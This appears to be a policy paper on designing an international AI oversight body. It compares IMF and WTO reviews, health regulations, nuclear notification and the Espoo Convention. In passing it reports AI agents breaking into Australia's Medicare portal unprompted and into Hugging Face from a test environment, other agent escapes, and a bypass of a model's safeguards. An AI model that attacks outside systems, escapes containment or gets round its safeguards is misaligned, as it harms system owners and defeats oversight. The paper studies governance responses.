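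This channel has the weakest evidence of the five, and it would give an international body the most to examine. To find out whether one country's lax rules were affecting others, the body would have to review every country's rules and subsidies, and the reasons for adopting them.

### A source state cuts off users elsewhere

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular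 frontier model.

The source state was the United States. Every state with users was affected, and American users lost access too. Anthropic learned of the order that afternoon and announced it the same day, so foreign customers had almost no warning.

The government was worried about a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found the bypass. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said that the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Lawyers disagree about whether export law applies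 when a foreigner uses a model that never leaves American servers.

Nobody disputes that the suspension happened or who ordered it, but how much harm it did is much less clear. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so few customers can have depended on it. A similar order in 2028, against a model that hospitals and banks had built into their daily work, would do more harm. According to the panel's earlier report, 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China, which leaves most countries with few alternatives at the frontier.

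Affected states can act in advance to limit the harm from losing access. Australia hopes that local data centers would preserve access in a diplomatic rupture, although an American company that owns one might still have to obey a US order to cut it off. The Australian government has told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026). If that is right, losing access would reduce a country's convenience and growth more than its security, at least for now.

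The order also showed that trying to reduce one cross-border risk can create another. Washington was trying to stop people, some of them abroad, from misusing a model, and in doing so cut off foreigners who had done nothing wrong. An international body that pressed for tighter control of dangerous models would make such orders more likely. If it also had to protect access, it would need a way to decide when closing a loophole justifies 18 days without a model.

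### Four questions for sorting a case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by cause: malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. That suits scientists, but it doesn't tell drafters which risks belong to an international body. Four questions come closer:

1. Does harm arise abroad?
2. How large is it?
3. Can the affected state protect itself?
4. Can anyone identify the source?

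The table applies them to the Medicare break-in, a domestic case and the Hugging Face intrusion. In the domestic case, also from the AI Incident Database, the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government that allegedly contained AI-generated citations and an invented legal quotation.

| | Medicare portal | Deloitte report | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad? | Yes, in Australia | No | None shown; both companies are American |
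| How large? | Minor | Public money and a flawed report | Larger, with parts of two companies' systems breached |
| Can the affected state protect itself? | Largely, by replacing old systems | Yes, by checking the work it pays for | Partly; Hugging Face caught the intrusion but did not prevent it |
| Source identifiable? | Yes, because OpenAI reported itself | Yes | Yes, within about a week |

The Deloitte case is domestic even if the model came from abroad, because the harm depended on a consultant who relied on the output and a client who accepted it. Australia could regulate both, and any country can require its contractors to check their footnotes.

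Medicare is the clearest cross-border case, but the harm was small. A body that acted only on large harms would have ignored it and missed the best warning so far that agents attack foreign systems unprompted. It seems better to judge an incident's size by the harm the same failure could do to a more critical target. This judgment is less certain, because it requires estimating damage that hasn't happened.

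A state's ability to protect itself depends on its expertise and money. Australia has a capable signals agency and can afford to retire an old portal. Most countries, according to the panel, lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model, and many of them run old software because they can't afford to replace it. The same agent in the same kind of system might be a minor problem in Australia but a serious one in a poorer country. If a mandate covered only harm that the affected state could not prevent, the body would have to judge how well each victim had defended itself, and few governments would welcome that after an attack.

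Australia could easily identify the source only because OpenAI chose to send the email. The portal's defenses had missed the break-in for almost three months. Someone running a copy of a model with public weights would have had no reason to tell Australia, which might still not know about the break-in. Identifying the source therefore depends on whether the source state requires its developers to keep logs and report what they find, which is a matter of domestic safeguards.

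The July Hugging Face incident meets the first test only if the mandate also covers failures that could have hit a foreign target. That wording would cover nearly every failure of an AI agent with internet access. Drafters could narrow it by asking who could have prevented the harm. Someone in the affected state could have done so in the Deloitte case, whereas in the Hugging Face case it was OpenAI. A foreign victim would have had no more say over OpenAI's test environment than Hugging Face did.

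The June suspension affected users abroad, most of their governments could do little about it, and everyone knew at once who was responsible. Only the size of the harm is in doubt. On these questions, the suspension has a better claim to international attention than Medicare does, but it was also a national security decision by the government least willing to accept international review. If drafters want Washington to join, they will probably have to exclude access decisions explicitly, because a general phrase such as "effects on other states" would include them.

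## How the IMF and the WTO review domestic policy for its effects abroad

A phrase like "effects on other states" can cover almost anything, and the IMF has spent nearly fifty years working out what it should mean for economic policy. In principle, IMF staff visit every member once a year, question the government about its budget, interest rates and banks, and report to a Board that represents all the members. The United States and China both take part. The IMF completed 138 of these reviews and related exercises in the year to April 2026, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

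One article of the IMF's founding treaty, Article IV, covers how members' policies affect other countries. The IMF's Board has applied it through three decisions, in 1977, 2007 and 2012, which all tried to deal with these effects while leaving governments in charge of domestic policy.

### What members agreed to in Article IV

Until the early 1970s, IMF members fixed the value of their currencies in gold, either directly or through the dollar. A member that moved its rate beyond a set limit without the IMF's agreement lost access to the IMF's money. After that system collapsed, a 1978 amendment let each member choose its own exchange arrangement, as long as it did not peg to gold. But a floating currency reacts to the government's domestic policies, so the same amendment introduced duties on those policies, and governments accepted outside questions about their budgets.

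Under Section 1 of Article IV, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces, each member undertakes to collaborate with the others on a stable system of exchange rates. In particular, it must:

1. "endeavor" to direct its economic and financial policies toward orderly growth with reasonable price stability
2. "seek" to promote stability through orderly economic and financial conditions
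3. "avoid" manipulating exchange rates to prevent its external accounts from adjusting or to gain an unfair competitive advantage
4. follow exchange policies compatible with these undertakings

The IMF Legal Department's *Article IV of the Fund's Articles of Agreement* (2006) calls members' duties on domestic policy "soft" and those on exchange rates "hard". It explains that members should not have to give up much sovereignty over domestic policies, even when those policies have an international impact.

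The IMF has made little use of the hard duty. To find a breach, it must show that a government acted for one of the two forbidden purposes, and it gives the government's explanation the benefit of any reasonable doubt. It has never formally found a member guilty of manipulation. In practice, surveillance relies on the soft duties and regular talks.

Section 3 requires the IMF to oversee the international monetary system and each member's compliance with Section 1. Members must supply the information the IMF needs for surveillance of their exchange rate policies, and consult with it when it asks. The principles the IMF adopts for those policies "shall respect the domestic social and political policies of members".

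This last clause protects members less than it seems to, because it limits the principles by which the IMF judges them but not the subjects it can ask about. IMF staff can tell a government that its deficit is too large, and the government decides whether to cut pensions or raise taxes. An AI treaty with the same clause would let reviewers ask how a country licenses laboratories, but it probably wouldn't let them tell the country to replace its courts with a regulator.

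A small group of members negotiated Article IV outside the Board, as a political compromise. Several directors and staff complained that its terms were vague, and one of the negotiators replied that the terms would gain precise meanings through experience. But by 2006, according to the Legal Department, the IMF had still not tried to clarify members' obligations for its country reviews.

### Three decisions on how to apply it

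The 1977 decision dealt with exchange rates. It required members to avoid manipulating them. It also said that members should calm disorderly currency markets and, when they intervened, consider the interests of other members, including the countries whose currencies they bought or sold. The decision already covered spillovers, but only from a single policy instrument. Because staff couldn't judge an exchange rate on its own, the Board told them to appraise it as part of a comprehensive analysis of the member's economy and strategy. Domestic policy was therefore part of the review from the beginning, as evidence for judging the exchange rate.

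In 2007 the IMF's Board reorganized surveillance around "external stability". A country was externally stable if its balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world, was unlikely to cause disruptive exchange rate movements. The IMF considered domestic policies insofar as they affected that stability, and the Board presumed that a government promoting stability at home was also meeting its responsibility to other countries.

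That presumption is fair for many policies, but it fails when a policy suits one country and hurts others. After the 2008 crisis, the US Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero and bought bonds to revive the American economy. Investors looking for better returns moved money into Brazil and other emerging economies, which pushed up those countries' currencies and hurt their exporters. Brazil's finance minister complained in 2010 of a "currency war". Because the policy was helping to stabilize the United States, the 2007 decision gave the IMF little basis for pressing the US government about the effects on Brazil.

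The 2007 decision also disrupted the IMF's consultations with China, one of the members it most needed to review. The decision listed "fundamental exchange rate misalignment" among the warning signs, and the rules for applying it required staff to use that label where it fitted. The IMF completed no consultation with China between 2006 and 2009, amid a dispute over how to describe the Chinese currency. It dropped the requirement in June 2009.

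IMF staff wrote in 2012 that the legal framework needed to "better cover all policy spillovers". The Board adopted the Integrated Surveillance Decision that July, and it took effect on 18 January 2013, according to the IMF's *Article IV Consultations under the New Integrated Surveillance Decision*. The text, published as the IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012), allows staff to raise a spillover in two situations:

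- **The policy also harms the member itself.** In reviewing a member's own stability, the IMF takes effects on others into account only "to the extent" that the policy undermines that stability.
- **The policy could disturb the whole system.** The IMF may raise spillovers that could significantly influence the operation of the international monetary system, for example by undermining global economic and financial stability. Relevant policies include those on exchange rates, interest rates, budgets, the financial sector and capital flows. The annual consultation must include a discussion of such effects.

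In the second situation, the IMF "may not and will not require" a member to change its policies for the sake of the system. It may suggest alternatives that work better for the system while still promoting the member's own stability. The decision only "encourages" members to follow policies that help the system, and its preamble rules out any new obligation. (The Board could not have created one without amending the treaty.)

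The invented cases below show where the lines fall.

| Policy | Threatens the member's own stability? | Effect abroad | What the IMF may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy public borrowing in a large economy | Yes | A debt crisis could spread | Advise a change for the member's own sake, taking the effects abroad into account |
| Very low interest rates in a large economy | No | Unstable capital flows in many countries | Discuss them and suggest an alternative that also keeps the member stable |
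| A tax break that draws firms from one small neighbor | No | Serious for the neighbor, slight for the system | Very little |

Most of the frontier AI problem resembles the second row. An IMF-style clause would probably let reviewers recommend a containment test that costs the source state more than it saves that state, because a suggestion must leave the member stable but need not make it better off. The source state could still refuse. The third row is more worrying for affected states, because an AI agent that repeatedly breaks into one poor country's hospitals may never disturb a global system.

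### A consultation with China

The IMF's 2026 consultations with China and the United States show the 2012 decision in use on the two states that matter most for frontier AI. Martin Mühleisen, a former IMF official, describes the findings in Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice*. China's case combines a cheap currency with government support for industry, both of which help Chinese exporters and hurt competing producers abroad. A consultation usually runs as follows:

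1. A staff team visits for about two weeks and questions officials, and often businesses and researchers too. Members deal with the IMF through their treasury, central bank or a similar agency, so the team knows whom to ask for.
2. The team gives the government its preliminary conclusions, which the IMF usually publishes.
3. Staff write a report, and other IMF departments review it. On China they estimated that the currency was potentially undervalued by 12 to 21 percent, after adjusting for prices and trading partners. They also blamed "unwarranted industrial policy" for part of the country's external imbalance.
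4. The Executive Board discusses the report. The director who represents the country can put its case, and other directors respond. The Board should normally reach conclusions within 65 days of the end of the staff's talks with the government, or three months for countries eligible for the IMF's low-income lending.
5. The IMF publishes the outcome, and normally the report as well if the government consents.

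The Board advised China to scale back this industrial policy "to mitigate international spillovers". Staff also called a shift toward household consumption an "overarching priority". That advice fits the 2012 formula, because it would benefit both Chinese households and foreign manufacturers. But the IMF was judging subsidies and the balance between saving and spending, which are central to domestic economic policy. It could not have assessed the effect on other countries without examining them.

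The US report was just as critical. Staff described American tariffs as a "negative supply shock" to the US economy and projected that government debt would reach 140 percent of GDP by 2031. They called the budget outlook "a growing global stability risk". The Board urged Washington to work constructively with trading partners on their concerns about fairness. Both governments received blunt criticism under the same text, which suggests that an international body can review rivals without taking sides. However, both had accepted the treaty decades earlier, and neither had to give outsiders access to laboratories.

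### Whether large members listen

The IMF's surveillance failed badly before the 2008 crisis. In 2011, the Independent Evaluation Office, which is part of the IMF but separate from its management, reported that staff had paid too little attention to the American financial system. It also found that staff suffered from groupthink and that some felt unable to criticize the IMF's largest shareholders. In-depth reviews of financial sectors were voluntary before the crisis, and the United States had not agreed to one. The IMF made these reviews mandatory in 2010 for countries with systemically important financial sectors, according to an IMF history of its surveillance.

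In 2011, the IMF also started writing spillover reports on China, the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until 2013, according to the IMF's *Spillover Reports*, they concentrated on the external effects of domestic policies. In the first round, staff found that American policies affected other countries mainly through financial markets. Few affected states could do this useful work alone, since a small country's finance ministry has no way to model the Federal Reserve's effect on the world. The IMF later organized the reports by theme, which made it easier both to study a shared problem and to avoid naming the country responsible.

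Better analysis did not necessarily bring the IMF more influence. A 2013 evaluation by its Independent Evaluation Office found that officials in large advanced economies were the most indifferent to the IMF's advice, while those in Asia, Latin America and large emerging markets were the most sceptical. The Bretton Woods Project, a London organization that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, had doubted in *Revamped IMF surveillance* (2012) that the new decision would sway the biggest members. Fourteen years later, the IMF's review of its surveillance still lists "traction", which includes influence on policymaking, as one of three core objectives.

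Mühleisen blames part of this on the IMF. None of the country findings on China and the United States appeared in the managing director's speech before the spring 2026 meetings, in the *World Economic Outlook* or in the ministers' communiqué. He cites evaluations from 2011 and 2014 that found staff softening their reviews of larger economies, where speaking candidly is riskier for their careers than conforming. He wants each report on a major economy to include a section on cross-border effects, with numbers where possible, and the IMF's main publications to repeat the findings.

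He may be too hopeful about publicity, since American and Chinese officials presumably knew what the reports contained. Influence is also hard to measure, because nobody knows what a government would have done without the advice. But the 2012 decision is also meant to let other members discuss a country's choices with it. An independent estimate of the damage can help a weaker government argue its case even if the stronger one ignores the IMF. For AI, such an estimate could help a country like Kenya a good deal, since it would otherwise have to rely on what a developer says.

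### How the list of subjects grew

Under the 2012 decision, the IMF always reviews policies on exchange rates, interest rates, budgets and the financial sector. It examines other policies "only to the extent that they significantly influence present or prospective" domestic or balance-of-payments stability. Staff call a subject that passes this test "macro-critical".

The IMF can apply the test to new subjects without changing its text. A hurricane that destroys a fifth of an island's annual output clearly affects its stability. Low employment among women might too, if it holds back growth and tax revenue for decades. The test sets no time limit on "prospective" effects, and most social problems affect the economy eventually. After its 2021 review, the IMF (2021) said that surveillance would need to cover climate change, inequality, demographics and digital technology "where macro-critical".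 It adopted a climate strategy that year and a gender strategy in 2022.

There is a good argument that an IMF reviewer who knows floods will bankrupt a government should take them into account, even though the treaty doesn't mention climate. But the IMF itself decides whether a subject qualifies for review, and it may want to work on that subject. In 2024 the Independent Evaluation Office examined how the IMF had applied its mandate to newer areas, and recommended clearer principles for deciding when to take one up and how far to go.

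In a speech in Washington in April 2025, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF suffered from "mission creep" and spent disproportionate time and resources on climate change, gender and social issues. He still wanted it to judge domestic policy, and asked it to be a "brutal truth teller" and to criticize China for policies that distorted the world economy. He also complained that the IMF had titled its 2024 report on external imbalances "Imbalances Receding".

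China made a matching request that October, asking for stronger country-level surveillance of the "spillover effects" of domestic economic policy. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) read this as a clear reference to American tariffs. Each government wants closer review of the other's policies, and both can get it only if they are treated equally, which gives them some basis for a shared mandate. Washington rejects global oversight of AI, but its own request shows that it does not object in general to international officials reviewing domestic policy.

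This dispute was the backdrop to the Comprehensive Surveillance Review of 2026. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) links the review to criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, and gives its expected timing as before the October meetings in Bangkok. The Board had already signaled some restraint. Business Report (2025) reported that in December 2025, while discussing advice on long-term spending, directors wanted the review to refine the guidance according to "macro-criticality and selectivity". They were keeping the test but asking staff to apply it more selectively.

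The result of the review is still unclear. The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told ministers in Bangkok that "We are also updating and upgrading our surveillance," but announced no new rules, according to WAM's *Global economy weathered latest shocks better than expected* (2026). The Board is due to conclude the review in the financial year that ends in April 2027, according to the IMF's *董事总经理关于执行局2027财年工作计划的声明*. Until a revised text appears, the 2012 decision is the one to work from.

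AI already qualifies for discussion at the IMF. Reuters' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* reports that the United States pressed members in Bangkok to call it "super intelligence". The final statement instead said that the uncertain impact of "advanced intelligence technologies" could amplify financial vulnerabilities. The IMF can therefore ask a government about AI investment bubbles or a model that disrupts payments. It has no obvious basis for asking about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which did not affect the monetary system.

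### The WTO's review of trade policy

The World Trade Organization (WTO) separates review from enforcement more sharply than the IMF does. Its Trade Policy Review Mechanism, set out in Annex 3 of the WTO's 1994 founding agreement, examines the impact of a member's trade policies on the multilateral trading system. Reviewers consider the member's wider economic needs and aims as background. The annex bars using the mechanism as "a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations" or for settling disputes, or to impose new commitments.

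The government under review writes a report, and the WTO's secretariat writes another. Other members then send questions and discuss both reports with the government, and the WTO publishes them. Although the reviews are meant to examine effects on other countries, the secretariat's reports cover largely domestic matters, including subsidies, government purchasing, product standards and intellectual property. The WTO allows reviews this broad but limits what others can do with the findings.

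How often a member comes up for review depends on its share of world trade:

| Members | Original cycle | Cycle since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest traders, with the EU as one | 2 years | 3 years |
| Next sixteen | 4 years | 5 years |
| Others | 6 years | 7 years, or longer for the least developed |

The WTO reviews members on a regular schedule, but it may also ask a member to bring its review forward after a policy change that could significantly affect its trading partners.

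This arrangement would suit AI, because frontier development is even more concentrated than trade. A body could rank states by computing power or number of frontier developers, then review the United States and China often and most others rarely. It would need moderately fewer staff, since applying the WTO's current intervals to 193 countries would mean about 29 reviews a year, compared with 43 on the cycle of the UN's human rights review. The larger benefit is that reviewers would spend their time on the countries where the risk originates.

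Governments may answer more openly when nobody can use the answers against them. Keeping the reviews separate from disputes has also helped them survive. They have continued even though the WTO's appeals body has been unable to function since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. A similar rule might persuade developers' home states to discuss near misses. But the WTO can keep its reviews free of consequences because it has other procedures, however damaged, for breaches. If an AI body had only the review, a state that admitted to poor containment and did nothing about it would face no further procedure.

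### What an AI body would start without

Several parts of these mandates would work for AI with little change, though the IMF's advantages are harder to copy. Scheduling reviews every year or every three years lets reviewers ask about a safeguard before it fails. In 2025, for example, reviewers could have asked how the United States made sure that developers monitored their agents during training. The IMF also separates what its staff may discuss from what they may require, which answers part of the sovereignty objection.

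The IMF draws on economic statistics that governments already collect for their own use. One country's exports also appear as another's imports, so comparing their records tends to expose false figures. Nothing similar exists for containment failures. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI reported it. Article VIII of the IMF's treaty also has a useful exception under which members need not supply information so detailed that it reveals the affairs of individual companies. This does the IMF little harm, since it mostly wants totals for an economy of millions of firms. The same exception would cripple an international AI body, because with perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world, almost any informative figure reveals the affairs of one of them.

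The 2012 decision lists symptoms of a monetary system that is working badly, including persistent external imbalances and volatile capital flows. Economists can measure these symptoms. For example, the IMF measures global imbalances by adding up every country's current account surplus or deficit, ignoring the sign (Atlantic Council, 2026). Even good data leave room for argument, though, and the estimate for China's currency has a range of nine percentage points. An AI body would first have to decide which system it was protecting. It might choose the security of computer networks that countries share, but experts still disagree about what the July 2026 break-outs were a sign of. Until they agreed on some symptoms, the phrase "significantly influences the system" would mean little.

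A government that needs a loan has a strong reason to listen to the IMF. An AI body would have nothing comparable to offer unless its members funded access to computing power. This difference matters less for source states. In the year to April 2026, the IMF gave new financing to 18 of its 191 members, and neither the United States nor China was borrowing from it. The IMF already reviews these two countries without financial pressure, and its modest influence on them is one reason to expect an AI body's influence to be similarly modest.

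Interest and charges on its loans have long helped the IMF pay for its staff, whereas a new AI body would depend on contributions from its members. If it shared costs by economic size, as many international organizations roughly do, the United States and China would pay the most, and they are the two governments it would most need to criticize.

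## Mandates that apply when harm may reach another state

The IMF and the WTO review their members on a regular schedule. Several treaties instead leave domestic policy mostly alone until a disease outbreak, a nuclear accident or a building project threatens another country. Such a mandate places little burden on governments in normal times. But it helps other countries only if they learn of the danger in time to act, and they usually depend for that warning on the government with the most reason to withhold it.

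### Which outbreaks a state must report

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic exposed a gap in the old version, which required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS began spreading in southern China in November 2002, and China, which had no duty to report a new disease, did not inform WHO until February 2003.

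The 2005 version added a test that works for diseases nobody has seen before. The current text, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), asks four questions in its Annex 2:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
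4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza is always notifiable, whatever the answers.

The first two questions don't mention other countries, so a state must report an outbreak that is serious and unusual even if it sees little risk of spread abroad. This makes sense because a government in the middle of an outbreak is a poor judge of whether the disease will cross borders. Under the annex, an event counts as serious if it poses a significant risk, even if few or no people have fallen ill yet.

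The 24 hours start only once the state has assessed the event, and a separate provision gives national authorities 48 hours to assess urgent reports. A government can therefore take up to three days after receiving such a report.

WHO can pick up reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government, and ask the state to verify them. The state must reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states ("should" replaced "may" in 2024). A country that detects a case that a traveler brought in from abroad must also report it within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

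Declaring an international emergency is a separate step with a narrower test. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The procedure is as follows:

1. WHO's director-general consults the state where the event is occurring.
2. If they agree that it is an emergency, the director-general asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether the event qualifies. The state may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement.
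3. The director-general makes the final decision and issues temporary recommendations. These expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

The affected government can't veto a declaration, but the Regulations define the director-general's recommendations as "non-binding advice".

### Duties that apply before an outbreak

The Regulations also contain duties that apply whether or not an event has occurred. Under Annex 1, each state must be able to detect unusual levels of illness or death throughout its territory, confirm what is happening, and start control measures. It needs laboratories, an emergency plan, and trained staff, with someone available around the clock. States had five years to build these capacities and could ask for extensions of up to four more.

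A treaty about the international spread of disease also covers rural clinics, because a duty to report an outbreak within 24 hours is of little use if nobody notices it for three months.

WHO cannot penalize a state that lacks the required capacities. States mostly assess themselves, although many have invited outside experts to check their capacities since 2016. The duty gives WHO grounds to ask about a state's health system and offer help, which is roughly as far as the IMF can go with a state's budget.

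### Whether states report in time

The best-known test of the 2005 rules was the outbreak in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases there from a notice on the city health commission's website and from an online alert service, not from a notification by the Chinese government. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China to verify the reports, and China provided information on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. How much the authorities knew before the end of December is still disputed.

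The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's members, reported in May 2021. Its chairs were Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. The panel found that the outbreak had probably met the conditions for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one. It also judged that the Regulations hindered rapid action more than they helped it. Faster reporting would have given governments more time, but the panel was just as critical of how they responded after the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month in which many of them waited to see what would happen.

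WHO was much quicker in 2026, when a rare form of Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Officials confirmed the outbreak in May, and WHO declared an emergency two days later, according to Associated Press' *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda* (2026). By then there were more than 300 suspected cases and 88 deaths, and two people had carried the disease to Uganda. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reported that WHO later concluded the outbreak had started in February. WHO (2026) counted more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths by mid-November.

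The virus was detected late, and there is no good evidence that Congo held back a report. Fighting in the region and a mobile mining population made the disease hard to trace. The deadline in the Regulations did not shorten the months before anyone identified the virus. Earlier detection depended on the domestic capacities in Annex 1, which the region evidently lacked.

States that know of an outbreak also have a reason not to report it, since other countries may restrict travel and trade. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The Regulations try to limit such bans. A state that blocks travelers or goods for more than 24 hours must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but can't lift the ban. A developer that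 reported an escaped agent might face a suspension, and its government might worry about foreign markets closing. Anthropic faced a suspension in June 2026 over a way around its safeguards. An AI reporting duty would probably need some protection for those who report promptly.

### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

WHO's members amended the Regulations again in June 2024. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that spreads widely, overwhelms health systems and disrupts society, or is at high risk of doing so. They also expanded the capacities that states need at home to include access to health services and "addressing misinformation and disinformation".

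An amendment to the International Health Regulations binds every party that doesn't reject it in time. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the 2024 amendments. The United States, which was already leaving WHO, rejected them on 18 July.

WHO's recommendations remain non-binding under the amended rules, so WHO could not "order global lockdowns", contrary to what the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (2025), said. The amended text also still provides for vaccination certificates on paper, although the secretaries of health and state said in a joint statement published by HHS that the amendments would compel countries to adopt digital health documents. The secretaries also objected that the new capacities could stifle scientific debate. This objection is stronger, because a duty to be able to counter disinformation does concern how a government treats speech at home.

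The amendments are some evidence for the American fear of "drift". In less than twenty years, a text about the international spread of disease gained a clause on domestic public debate. But members negotiated that clause openly, and any government could refuse it, as the United States did.

WHO's members tried to calm such fears in the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that they adopted in May 2025. The agreement denies the secretariat any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's domestic law or policies, or to require travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns (WHO, 2025). WHO had no such powers before the agreement. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this text without giving up much, since it rules out orders but still allows questions and recommendations.

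The agreement cannot open for signature until WHO's members adopt an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. Members now aim to finish the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Three more rounds of talks are due between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The dispute resembles the bargain over access to AI that Stauffacher proposed. Negotiators of that bargain should expect the details of access to take at least as long to settle as the safety rules, and making the rules wait for those details would be risky.

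### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Swedish officials first suspected a leak at the plant, then traced the contamination to the east. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. By then, fallout had reached several countries. Had their governments been warned, they could have told people earlier to keep cattle indoors or avoid fresh milk.

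Within five months, states had adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It covers accidents that cause, or may cause, an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state responsible must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected. According to the IAEA, the state can notify those countries directly or through the agency.

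The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the cause if known, and the general characteristics of the release. Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires the state to supply only the data it has at the time, so it can send an incomplete warning at once and add to it later. That would suit AI incidents, because a developer may know that an agent has escaped long before it knows how.

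The convention is narrow, and it has four notable gaps:

- A state doesn't have to report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, or a near miss.
- The list of covered facilities and activities includes reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport, but not nuclear weapons. States may report a weapons accident if they wish.
- The state that had the accident decides whether the release could matter to others. The text sets no radiation level that would settle the question and no deadline in hours.
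- It says nothing about how to build or run a reactor. The flawed design and badly managed test that caused Chernobyl were outside its scope, and states dealt with safety in a separate treaty eight years later.

The third gap mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. France's nuclear safety institute calculated that it had probably come from between the Volga and the Urals. No state reported an accident, and Russia denied that its Mayak plant, in that region, was the source. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded from the chemistry and the weather that Mayak was the most likely origin. Because the levels measured in Europe were too low to harm anyone, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report even if the plant was responsible. The affected countries never got an official explanation of what had failed.

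With a similar wording for AI, the source state could have treated the Medicare break-in as too minor to report.

### Projects that may affect a neighbor

The Espoo Convention applies earlier, before anyone has built anything. European and North American states adopted it in 1991 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and it covers listed projects such as oil refineries, large dams and nuclear power stations. Each party must assess the environmental effects of a listed project that is likely to cause "significant adverse transboundary impact", in the words of the text from UNECE. The exchange between the two states works like this:

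1. The source state notifies any state that may be affected as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public.
2. The affected state says whether it wants to take part. If it does, it receives the assessment, and its people can comment as well.
3. The two governments discuss the effects, ways to reduce them and possible alternatives, including not building the project.
4. The source state decides. It must take due account of the comments and the consultations, and send the other state its decision with reasons.

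The affected state can't veto a project, but it can challenge a source state that says nothing about one. If it believes that a project will harm it and the two governments can't agree, it can take the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent. Each side appoints one expert, and those two choose a third as president. The commission determines only whether a significant adverse effect across the border is likely. It is supposed to do so within two months, or four at most.

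The first inquiry concerned the Bystroe Canal, a shipping channel that Ukraine began dredging through the Danube delta in 2004. Romania, on the other side of the delta, complained that Ukraine had not followed the convention. According to what appears to be a leaked American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, Ukraine replied that the convention didn't apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory. The argument was weak, since the convention exists for projects in one state that affect another.

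The commission reported in the summer of 2006, about two years after the complaint. All its members, including the Ukrainian expert, agreed that significant effects were likely. They pointed to the loss of floodplain where fish spawn and birds nest, and to sediment that would harm fish downstream. The dredging resumed anyway in November, according to Danube Watch's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006).

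Early in 2008, Danube Watch's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008) described the project as moving toward dialogue. But that May, the parties to the convention found Ukraine in breach and warned it not to continue the work, according to Mediafax's *Espoo Convention* (2008). Ukraine and Romania did not sign an agreement on how to notify and consult each other until November 2022, according to EPL, a Ukrainian environmental law group. A few months later they were arguing again, after Ukraine deepened the channel to export grain during the war.

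The inquiry succeeded at establishing facts. An expert Ukraine had chosen rejected his own government's position, probably because the commission had to answer a scientific question rather than assign blame. A similar panel could help when two governments disagree about whether a model is likely to attack systems abroad. But the procedure took two years, which is a very long time in AI. It was far too slow to influence the first dredging, and its finding did not stop the second.

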